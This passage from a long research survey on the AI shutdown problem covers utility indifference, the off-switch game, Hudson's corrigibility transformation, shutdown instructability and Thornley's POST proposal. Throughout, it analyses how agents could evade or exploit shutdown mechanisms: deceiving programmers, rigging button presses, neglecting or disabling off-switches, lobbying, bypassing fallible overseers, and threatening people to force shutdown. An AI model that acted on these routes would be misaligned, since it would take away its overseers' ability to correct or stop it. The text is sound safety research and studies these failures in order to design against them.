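qN + (1 − q)(S + f) = qN + (1 − q)(S + N − S) = N.

The chance of a press has dropped out, so the agent won't give up any amount of U_N, however small, to change it.

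In the earlier example, acting normally was worth 10 without a press and left the chance of a press at 0.5, while deceiving the programmers was worth 9 and cut the chance to 0.1. Suppose that shutting down is worth 1. The correction is 9 after the normal action and 8 after the deception, so the expected utilities are:

- acting normally: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 10
- deceiving the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (1 + 8) = 9

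Deception now leaves the agent worse off by exactly the effort it takes. The programmers no longer have to find the right payoff for shutdown, because if they had set it to 1,000 instead of 1, the correction would be 999 lower. The correction also rises with N, so an agent that wins the lottery still loses nothing if the button is pressed.

After the button is pressed, the agent shuts down as U_S directs. The correction depends only on the first action, so it adds the same constant to every second-step option and can't affect the choice between them. Before the agent observes whether the button has been pressed, it acts exactly like a maximiser of U_N that believes the button won't be pressed. Soares and colleagues prove both results, which together seem to give a designer full performance until the press and obedience after it.

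Such an agent violates Option Set Independence because the utility it assigns to a shutdown depends on what it could have done without one. If the best future without a press is worth 10, the agent also values a shutdown at 10 and prefers a sure 15. If a new opportunity makes the best such future worth 20, the agent values the shutdown at 20 and prefers it to the sure 15. Thornley's Second Theorem, which would otherwise imply that the agent has a preference between most short and long trajectories, therefore does not apply.

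### No reason to keep the off-switch working

Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* requires the agent to want to preserve its shutdown switch even when it can modify itself, but the correction gives the agent no reason to preserve the switch.

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. With careless software, U_N is 10, but the machines would keep running after a shutdown command, which U_S scores at −1,000,000. With careful software, the machines would stop safely, which U_S scores at 0, but the extra work lowers U_N to 9.99. The correction for the careless software is 10 + 1,000,000, so the agent gets 10 even if the button is pressed. Careful software would get it only 9.99, so it writes the careless software. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in U_N and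 however much damage the machines would do.

By the same reasoning, the agent has no incentive to keep the button working. It would not spend a minute repairing a broken wire in the button, and it would remove a working wire if it had a slightly better use for the copper.

This failure is hard to remove, because an agent that was sure the button would never be pressed, and cared only about U_N, would write the same careless software. An agent that must act exactly like a U_N maximiser until the button is pressed can't also use resources to keep its successors obedient. Soares and colleagues conclude that two of their own demands conflict, and they leave open how much an agent should do to preserve obedience. Requiring it to do everything it can would be a bad answer, since it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

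They report that a later version of Armstrong's method, from 2015, avoids this failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs. Suppose the button will be pressed with probability 0.9, and someone offers the agent a bet that wins 1 if the button isn't pressed and loses 5 if it is. An agent that acts as if the button won't be pressed takes the bet, even though it loses 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4 on average.

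Much also depends on which reward the designer compensates for. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tests a simple version that gives the system the reward it would expect once it had reached the state with the button. This can give the system a reason to avoid that state, or to turn itself into an agent with no button. Carey suggests basing the compensation on what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown.

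### Managing the news

N(a) is an average over the futures in which the button isn't pressed, and the agent can raise it by changing which futures those are. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. U_N is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, and whether the button is pressed is independent of the coin, then N = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

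The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so N = 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the correction gives the agent 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

This is managing the news, which means arranging in advance for shutdown to come with bad news and continued operation with good news. Soares and colleagues take the phrase from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it to criticise evidential decision theory. Under that theory, an action is good if learning that you had taken it would be good news.

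The incentive can be much stronger than in the coin example. If the good outcome had a chance of one in a thousand, watching would be worth 0.01, and an arm that pressed the button in every other case would still be worth 10. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that people would press the button. The agent also has a reason to remove anything that leads to a press after good news. What counts as good news depends on U_N, which may be mistaken, so people may most want to press the button when the agent thinks things are going well. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent would then have an incentive to change those people.

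Armstrong's 2010 construction would not reward the arm in this way. It compares only worlds with the same history up to X, so if the coin has already landed by then, it compares tails worlds only with other tails worlds. But the arm guarantees a press whenever the coin lands tails, so U₀ for those worlds becomes zero divided by zero. Armstrong warns about this division and recommends a quantum event partly to avoid it. A designer can't use that solution for a button that people, or an agent's arm, can press.

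### Replacing conditioning with intervention

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the news problem. If an agent that has built the arm conditions on "no press", it can infer that the coin landed heads. The agent could instead intervene, which means supposing that something from outside holds the button up while everything else goes on as before. The coin's odds then stay the same, so U_N has an expected value of 5 with or without the arm.

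If the designer only puts this 5 into the correcting term in place of N, the agent still builds the arm. With the arm, the agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 5 in compensation if it lands tails, so the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, compared with 5 for watching. To remove the incentive, the compensation has to depend on what has actually happened. After the coin has landed tails and the arm has pressed the button, the agent should get what U_N would have given it in that same situation without the press, which is 0. The arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

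This removes the agent's reason to build the arm but gives it no reason not to. If the arm were useful for anything else, the agent would build it. The careless software still scores higher, 10 to 9.99, because the correction makes up for any loss in U_S. The agent also still takes the bet against a press, because it plans for a future in which nobody presses the button.

### Events that the agent cannot rig

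Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a robot that decides who gets an "18 and over" wristband at a concert and later sells drinks at the bar. Half the guests are old enough, and judging by appearance is right two times in three. The robot loses a point if it asks for identification or if a random human check, which happens one percent of the time, catches a mistake. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. If the robot were rewarded only for giving out wristbands correctly, it would give them to guests who look old enough. With both rewards, it gives a wristband to everyone. This earns it 0.99 points per guest, while giving wristbands only to those who look old enough earns about 0.50.

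The wristband corresponds to the button because the robot can influence an event that its later reward depends on. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if the agent's policy doesn't affect its probability, and they try to replace the riggable event with an unriggable one.

One replacement is "the guest would have a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for identification". Handing out extra wristbands can't change whether this is true, so the robot now serves exactly those guests it believes are old enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that any event defined by what would happen under a fixed default policy is unriggable. But if the robot's reward depends on what people would have done in a hypothetical case, they can't control it through what they actually do, and pressing a real button might have no effect.

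The second replacement leaves people in control. The robot earns its reward for drinks only for guests whom a human has checked at random. It can't change the chance of a check or tell in advance who will be checked, so it treats every guest honestly. In the general theorem, the agent pursues the reward intended for the real event once that event is certain whatever the agent does. The designer therefore needs random events that the agent can neither influence nor rule out. A shutdown button would need something similar, such as some presses whose probability the agent can't change.

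They also prove a result about what they call effective disbelief. Suppose that the agent gets a fixed reward c if an unriggable event Z happens and its normal reward R otherwise. The expected reward of any policy is then

c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × (expected R given not Z).

The policy can't change either probability, so the agent can only improve the last factor, and it acts as if Z were impossible. The agent with the mechanical arm also acts as if a button press were impossible, but it can rig the press, which lets it manage the news.

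Armstrong and O'Rourke show how to switch an agent from a reward R to a reward R′ after a chosen time t. Just after t, the agent receives an extra reward of V(R) − V(R′), where V(R) is the most it could still have expected under R and V(R′) is what it now expects under R′. They prove that this makes the agent act optimally for R up to t and for R′ afterwards. Both values take into account what has happened by t, so the agent gets no extra compensation if things went badly before then.

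However, the agent has no reason to protect this compensatory reward, because deleting it would not change the total the agent expects. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less, (1 − ε)V(R′) for some small ε. The agent then expects V(R) + εV(R′), so it benefits slightly from doing well after the switch. They think such an agent would probably still behave as the theorem describes, but they do not prove it.

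### An agent that can rewrite its own reward

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that part of the first failure comes from Soares and colleagues' model, in which nothing in the world can alter the agent's utility function. Holtman instead makes the reward function part of the world, so the agent or anything else can change it, and the agent judges such changes by its current reward function.

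Holtman simulates a factory run by an agent with perfect foresight. Each petrol car is worth 2 before people press a "stop petrol cars" button and −2 afterwards, and each electric car is worth 1 throughout. If the agent leaves people alone, they press the button at the end of the sixth timestep. The agent can build nine cars in a timestep instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later or earlier press. Without a correction, it lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect. In one version of the simulation, the lobbying stops if electric cars are worth exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press.

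Holtman's correction makes the agent do this balancing itself. When the button is pressed, the agent receives V_N − V_S, where V_N is what an agent with the normal reward function could still earn and V_S is what an agent with the shutdown reward function could still earn. Both are calculated from the actual state of the world at that moment. In the coin example, V_N after tails is 0, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. In Holtman's simulations, the corrected agent did not lobby at any of the five lobbying strengths tested.

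The correction also gives the agent a reason to protect its shutdown instructions. If the agent keeps them intact, it gets V_S after a press plus a correction of V_N − V_S, for a total of V_N. If it corrupts them, and the altered agent would get only W < V_S by the original standard, the correction is still V_N − V_S, because it is calculated for an intact agent. The total is then V_N − (V_S − W), a loss of V_S − W. Holtman proves that the agent therefore prefers to keep its instructions intact whenever a press has some chance of happening. In Soares and colleagues' version, the correction would make up for this loss.

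But this protects only the reward function. If the agent lets equipment it would need after a button press break down, V_S falls and the compensating reward rises to match. In one simulation, the factory will lose its ability to make electric cars at the tenth timestep unless the agent makes one fewer car at the third, and the corrected agent lets this happen. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever V_S would fall below a set minimum, and the agent then protects the equipment. With the penalty, it also builds a second assembly line that obeys a stop signal rather than one that ignores it and is equally easy to build.

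The penalty works only for harms that the shutdown reward function measures. Holtman's function counts finished petrol cars, so the agent has no reason to stop a sub-agent that builds only petrol engines. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer sub-agents they can redirect, but does not prove this.

#### What the proofs cover

Holtman proves that before a press the agent acts exactly like one with only the normal reward and the penalty, and that after a press it acts exactly like one with only the shutdown reward. The proof assumes that the agent's chosen action always leaves its reward function unchanged, and that neither the rewards nor the behavior of the rest of the world depends on which reward function the agent carries.

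Holtman also claims that the agent meets all five of Soares and colleagues' demands, but these theorems do not establish that it leaves the button alone. In the simulations, the agent leaves the button alone if pressing or disabling it would reduce that timestep's production by one percent. If tampering has no effect on production, the agent may press the button, disable it or do neither. If tampering raises production by one percent, the agent either presses the button or disables it. Holtman therefore advises designers to make tampering difficult enough to reduce production. For example, the agent could stop unless it keeps receiving messages signed with a secret key. Disabling the button would then require breaking the encryption or attacking the people who hold the key.

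The assumption that the agent keeps its reward function can fail. Holtman imagines a cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction from its reward function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, the agent would hold out for about 5,000 cars, but it might also devote a lot of resources to guarding against remote dangers such as meteorites. Anyone who threatened its reward function could extort cars from it, even if the threat was not very credible.

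The agent also plans as if nobody will press the button. In one run, it interrupts production at the sixth timestep to install an upgrade for petrol cars, but the button is pressed before the agent can use the upgrade. Holtman mentions a later result in which an agent meets all the demands and still does some lobbying for other reasons.

### Learning from interruptions

A designer can also leave the reward alone and look at what an agent learns when people interrupt it, as Orseau and Armstrong do in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes their proposal as an agent that pursues its original goal until it receives a shutdown signal, then shuts down.

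A robot may learn to avoid being stopped, depending on its learning algorithm. Suppose a robot can get a reward of 10 at the end of a left corridor or 6 at the end of a right one. Half the time, operators stop it midway along the left corridor and make it go home with nothing. Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, estimates the value of a choice from the actions that follow it, including those the operators force on the robot. It puts the value of the left corridor at 5, so the robot learns to go right and avoid the operators. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, estimates the value from the best action available at the next step, even if the robot did something else. It puts the value of the left corridor at 10, so the robot keeps going left.

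Q-learning passes this test in the sense that, with enough uninterrupted experience, it arrives at the same values as if nobody had ever stopped the robot. But this holds only if the robot does not learn about the interruption. A robot that can observe the stop signal may learn that going on never works after the signal, and Q-learning will then value the left-hand corridor at 5 as well. The shutdown problem is about agents that know about both themselves and the shutdown signals, but Orseau and Armstrong's proposal, as Hudson notes, requires a model whose states include neither.

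### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson tries to avoid that restriction by treating shutdown as one kind of change to an agent's goal and letting the agent reject any such change, without penalty, as part of each action. The agent then has no reason to use resources to block the signal. The designer rewards each action according to how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all changes, and adds a small bonus δ if the agent accepts them.

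Suppose that an agent can walk straight to a target, passing a tile that may trigger a shutdown signal, or first make a detour to push a button that blocks the signal. With illustrative numbers, the values are:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Walk straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10 + δ |
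| Block the signal first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Block the signal first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9 + δ |

The best action is now to walk straight there and accept shutdown, however small δ is. The agent considers only the reward for its current action, so it is indifferent to whether its goal survives. It can still plan ahead, because that reward already includes the later benefits that the original goal would have brought.

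Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if changes sent through the approved channels had no effect on it. The transformed goal meets this definition because its reward is calculated as if the agent had refused those changes. Hudson proves that, until the first request for a change, the agent achieves the original goal as well as an agent that pursued it directly. This result requires that the original goal place no intrinsic value on its own survival, and that the world respond to the agent's actions, not to which goal it has. Hudson also proves that the agent will let people interrupt an action already under way.

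The transformed agent would not gain by building the arm in the coin example either. An agent that refused the shutdown would carry on whether or not the arm pressed the button, so the arm would still be worth 5. Supposing that the agent refuses has the same effect here as holding the button up from outside.

Hudson tested the method in small simulated grids. In one, an approved channel sent a shutdown signal 90 percent of the time as the agent passed a certain tile. After 64 training runs in each of two versions of the task, the transformed agents shut down in 89 and 92 percent of cases, while agents trained by four other methods did so in fewer than 10 percent. In most runs, agents that had no way to refuse learned to disable the signal instead. In another grid, agents collected fruit and could trigger a change to their goal by picking certain unripe ones. The transformed agents accepted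 the change in 95 to 98 percent of cases. Offering a large reward for accepting worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, but the acceptance rate fell to 74 percent when fruit was scarce. Hudson also found that language models disabled a monitor much less often when prompted to act as if they would disable it but not to do so, although this mainly tests whether they follow that instruction.

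The method still requires that blocking changes always take some effort because, as Hudson acknowledges, an agent otherwise has no strict reason to avoid blocking them. An action that serves the original goal and happens to break the button would still earn its full reward. Designers also have to give the agent a working way to refuse shutdown, which would be dangerous if training failed to teach it to prefer accepting. In a complex setting, the reward has to come from a trained predictor, so errors in its predictions become errors in the agent's goal.

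The transformation alone does not make the agent build obedient successors, which was also the first failure of utility indifference. Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse changes on behalf of every agent it creates, and penalizes it for creating one that is not corrigible. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain from creating such an agent, and Hudson proves that it therefore never creates one. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create non-corrigible agents. Hudson suggests approximating the list for now with actions that train a neural network on a non-corrigible goal, and leaves a complete definition to later work.

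## The case for agents that defer to humans or want to be shut down

Utility indifference and Hudson's transformation are meant to leave the agent with nothing to gain or lose from a button press. Other researchers want the agent to prefer that people decide whether to shut it down. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study an agent that tries to achieve what its overseer wants without being sure what that is. They find that this uncertainty can give the agent a reason to keep its off-switch working.

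### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a human, and one action that the robot could take. The action is worth U to the human. She knows U, which may be negative, but she can't write down her preferences for the robot, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act without asking, for example by disabling the off-switch. This is worth U.
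- Propose the action and wait. The human either lets the robot go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot scores every outcome by the human's utility. Suppose it thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

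Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. Whatever U is, waiting yields the larger of U and 0, while acting yields U and switching off yields 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of the expected gain from good actions and the expected loss avoided on bad ones. Here these are 6 and 4, so the advantage is 4.

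Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good will wait, because waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.8. The same reasoning underlies the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that uses it well. Thorstad also appeals to belief updating in his argument against the theorems.

The robot waits only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of how good the action was, waiting would be worth 1 and the robot would act immediately. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off while a rational human is there to decide. This meets one of Soares and colleagues' requirements without a correcting term.

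### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. This is also the probability that the robot would do harm by acting without asking. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that would otherwise act will wait only for a human who errs less often than it would. At 99 percent confidence, it waits only if the human errs less than one time in a hundred. So the better an agent gets at judging what people want, the better its overseer has to be.

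A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch. But it is harder to accept that an agent may decide for itself which of its overseers can't be trusted with one.

They also analyse a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, assuming that the robot's beliefs about the action's value U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then σ²R − |μ|C, where R is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving the action rises with U, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. For given R and C, more uncertainty therefore makes the robot more willing to wait.

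A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, this works but makes the robot less valuable to the human, because it ignores available evidence. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about normally distributed beliefs and the pattern of human mistakes. They let the human err at one rate when the action is good and at another when it is bad. The value of waiting is the expected gain from the good actions the human allows, minus the expected loss from the bad ones the human fails to stop.

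The two kinds of mistake can have different effects. Suppose the human in the example stops every bad action but also blocks 70 percent of the good ones. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, while acting is worth 2, so the robot bypasses the human.

### Agents that learn elsewhere or start from an error

In this game, the robot can learn only from the human's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name as an important limitation. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Suppose the human errs 10 percent of the time, so that waiting is worth 5. If the robot could study the human's past choices until it erred only 5 percent of the time, deciding alone would be worth 5.5. An agent that defers in order to learn has no reason to defer once it has learned enough, a difficulty that Arbital calls the problem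 of fully updated deference.

The theorem also assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers whatever might be wrong with it. Carey removes this assumption in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider framework in which a machine learns a person's goals while helping to achieve them. Carey's agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky option's value and advises the agent. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the agent read −50 as +54.

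An agent with this error takes the risky option whatever the human advises, because it is sure it will get either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. In 5 percent of games this choice loses 50, an average of 2.5 per game, which is more than the other games can make up. A shutdown button does not help, because the agent expects to gain by ignoring it.

Carey then supposes that the designer hard-codes obedience to the button. The human can now advise the safe option and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. With this policy, the human gets 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can find a way to avoid the button, it does so, and the human again suffers the large loss.

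*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives two reasons why an agent might not defer. Agents might not value learning, and even those that do might not be certain to learn our actual preferences. Whether an agent defers can also depend on its decision rule. If the human errs one time in a hundred, waiting is worth 5.9 on average, but its worst result is −10, so an agent that judges each option by its worst possible result switches itself off. An agent that doubts whether presses reflect what people want is in much the same position as one whose overseer makes many mistakes.

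### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the human rational but let each player see only part of the situation. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

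| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from its waiting. The human does best to block execution on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the human follows the same rule and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the human does best with an agent that sometimes bypasses the off-switch.

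Giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the agent always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the best policy has the agent run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the agent less information can also make it defer less, and that adding one message to those it can send can turn an agent that always waits into one that almost never does.

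Always waiting is optimal if the human already knows everything the agent knows, or if the agent can tell the human all of it. Capable agents may often know far more than they can explain, so neither condition is easy to meet.

Bypassing the switch helps the human in the file example but can be disastrous in Carey's game, where the agent is faulty. Both agents calculate that they will do better by ignoring the human. A person who wants a shutdown button in case the agent's calculations are wrong therefore can't rely on those calculations to stop the agent from bypassing the button.

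### Shutdown instructability

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt start from the behaviour that the human needs, whatever goal produces it. Their model has an agent that acts, a human who may then request shutdown, and an agent that acts again. For example, a chatbot might use the conversation to discourage the user from leaving, or open a new window after being told to stop. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

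- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any sub-agents shut down with certainty.
- **Vigilance:** the agent's behaviour leaves the human in a position where she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect it to be better than letting the agent continue.
- **Caution:** shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero for the human, where zero is a neutral level.

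Caution is meant to prevent an agent from making itself indispensable. If an agent arranged for its shutdown to cause a blackout, a vigilant human might never request shutdown, and the agent would still be perfectly obedient.

Carey and Everitt prove that the human's expected utility from a shutdown instructable agent is at least zero. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutdown, the vigilant human requests shutdown and the obedient agent complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The agent's policy is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which is worth at least zero by the caution condition. The result holds even if the human requests shutdown more often than necessary, whereas the robot in the off-switch game may bypass such an overseer.

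Carey and Everitt also compare this agent with one that shuts down whenever it should, whether or not it follows instructions. A chatbot of the second kind might manipulate the user, do the opposite of what the user then requests, and still shut down at the right times. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would be worse than no chatbot. Obedience and vigilance together prevent this. They prove that an agent has both if and only if it remains at least as good as shutdown under every change in the human's values and behaviour that keeps her vigilant.

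The guarantee allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might let it continue, because the cure outweighs the manipulation.

Building an agent from these conditions is also hard. Carey and Everitt suggest choosing the best policy among those that satisfy all three, but vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that a designer who had that function could have the agent maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest approximations, such as having the agent explain the consequences of its plans and avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.

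### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to make deference independent of whether the agent thinks it is useful. The agent has five utility functions, listed here from the most to the least important:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human, and −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for any change in the predicted chance that the off-switch works.
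3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. The task: ordinary usefulness, with values between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a violation of the other four. Suppose B is 10, the weight on deference is 3 and the weight on the task is 0.01. Acting instead of waiting then loses 3 × 2 = 6 points on deference, while the best and worst possible task results differ by only 0.2 points.

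Nayebi proves that, in a one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game, every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and pursues the task only after doing all of these. The proof does not require the human to be rational or the agent to be unsure what the human wants.

The drawback is that Nayebi's agent would also wait for the toddler, and in the file example it would average 1 instead of 1.75 if it could not communicate. But Nayebi does let the agent send messages. If it told the human which code it had, the human could block both bad combinations, and the average would rise to 2.

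Large weights address the worry that an aversion to tampering might be too weak, but they don't ensure that the agent has learned the right aversion. For example, the truthfulness score is calculated for each statement separately, so an agent could mislead people with a selection of true statements and still get a full score. Nayebi accepts that learning accurate versions of the five functions remains a problem. He proves that the probability of a failure in one round is at most a constant times the errors in the agent's utility function and planning, but this bound depends on the largest utility error in any possible situation, which ordinary testing may miss. Another theorem gives a similar bound for agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves.

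He also proves that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting the human, and vice versa. His own design is both corrigible and beneficial if the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless, because it then satisfies Carey and Everitt's conditions.

#### What nobody can check in general

Nayebi then considers agents that an attacker has modified. He proves that no procedure can correctly determine, for every such agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop, which no procedure can answer for every program.

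An agent could behave perfectly while it runs some program in the background, then disable its off-switch if the program ever stops. Anyone who could tell whether this agent stays corrigible forever could also tell whether the program stops. A procedure that could tell whether any given agent stays corrigible forever would therefore solve the halting problem.

This does not prevent a designer from proving that a particular agent is safe, especially one built to be easy to analyse. Nayebi also identifies a decidable case, in which the auditor looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. A randomized test can then certify the agent in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor of the result without revealing how the agent works. The certificate covers only the chosen period, so an agent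 that waits until afterwards to disable its off switch would pass.

### Agents that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson's agent has shutdown as its only final goal, which makes it shutdown-seeking in the sense of Thornley's First Theorem. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (March 2026) also examines giving an AI this goal.

If an agent that wants to be shut down escapes its restrictions, it can use its freedom to shut itself down, whereas an agent that wants to make paperclips can use it to gather resources and protect itself. Wängberg and colleagues, who list giving an agent this goal among the possible approaches to corrigibility, note that the damage is then likely to be limited. Goldstein and Robinson argue that such an agent also works as a tripwire, because if it turns itself off when its operators thought it couldn't, they learn that it had a dangerous ability.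 They also argue that developers might be able to train this goal by reinforcement learning.

To get any work out of the agent, its operators have to keep the button out of its reach and press it only when the work is done. Carey's game shows that if shutdown is too easy to obtain, a working agent may shut down as well as a faulty one. When the designer gives the agent a large reward for shutting down, both do so. The faulty agent does no harm, but the average result is 0, compared with 0.9 for the agent with hard-coded obedience.

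Shutting down the agent may also cause problems. Carey and Everitt point out that abruptly switching off a system in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous, and that a system might have handed its work to other agents. An agent that cares only about its own shutdown has no reason to prevent either problem, so it can fail their caution condition.

The main objection to an agent that wants to be shut down is that it may misbehave to make that happen. This is why Soares and colleagues wanted agents to have no reason to cause the shutdown button to be pressed. Shutdown is the only final goal of Goldstein and Robinson's agent, so it has no other final goal that would give it a reason not to misbehave. If the button will be pressed with probability 0.95 if the agent finishes its work and 0.99 if it threatens people, it has a reason to threaten people.

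Goldstein and Robinson argue that their agent need not make threats to get shut down, but that depends on what else would get it shut down. Operators could remove the incentive to make threats by shutting the agent down whenever it asked, but then it would have no reason to work. They could instead refuse to shut down an agent that makes threats, but that would leave a dangerous agent running, and the agent may not believe they would refuse. Using an agent that wants to be shut down looks most workable for short tasks, where honest work leads to shutdown quickly and almost certainly. On a task that takes months, the agent has much longer to find a faster way to get someone to shut it down.

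## The case for agents with no preference about when they are shut down

An agent that wants to be shut down may misbehave to bring it about, and an agent that wants to stay on may misbehave to prevent it. The agent that Thornley proposes has no preference either way. It satisfies a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
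2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

For example, an agent that makes money for its user might prefer ⟨0, 5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩, because both have length 2 and the first earns more. It has no preference between either of these and ⟨3, shutdown⟩, which has length 1.

The Second Theorem rules out this pattern for agents with complete preferences. It doesn't apply to an agent that satisfies POST, because that agent has preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths. Such an agent can prefer more money to less without preferring to be shut down earlier or later.

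In 2024, Thornley called this plan the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. Agents with no preference about when they shut down won't give up anything to change the timing, and people can make sure that interfering with shutdown always requires giving up a little. The plan's core principle was Timestep Dominance. In 2025, Thornley renamed the plan the POST-Agents Proposal and called a similar principle Neutrality. He proves Neutrality from POST and some conditions that he expects competent agents to satisfy, then extends it to a stronger principle, Neutrality+, to show that such agents can also be useful.

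### Why POST might be easier to train

Thornley thinks POST will be easier to train than obedience to whatever people want or a reliable aversion to tampering, because it depends only on when shutdown happens. Developers can define shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so they can measure a trajectory's length by counting timesteps and don't have to judge whether the agent manipulated anyone.

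POST also permits almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, including unintended ones such as a preference for making paperclips. In practice, Thornley only has to rule out agents that value resisting shutdown for its own sake. He argues that developers therefore only need to get POST right the first time. If the agent's other preferences turn out badly, they can shut it down and retrain it.

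*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) uses a reward function that penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. This encourages the agent to choose randomly between lengths, which counts as lacking a preference under Thornley's behavioural definition.

### From trajectories to lotteries

A deployed agent chooses between lotteries, so POST alone does not determine what it will do. Thornley classifies pairs of lotteries by which trajectory-lengths have positive probability. Let A be a lottery that gives length 1 with probability 0.6 and length 2 with probability 0.4.

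| Lottery to compare with A | Possible lengths in common | Type of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1 with probability 0.9, length 2 with probability 0.1 | all | same-length |
| Length 1 for certain | some | part-shared-length |
| Length 3 with probability 0.2, length 4 with probability 0.8 | none | different-length |

The name "same-length" is a little misleading. Two lotteries are same-length if the same lengths of life are possible in both, even if they give very different probabilities to a long life.

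Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between same-length lotteries (POSL). He thinks developers could train agents to satisfy POSL directly, by the same method as POST, but he also proves that it follows from POST and three further conditions.

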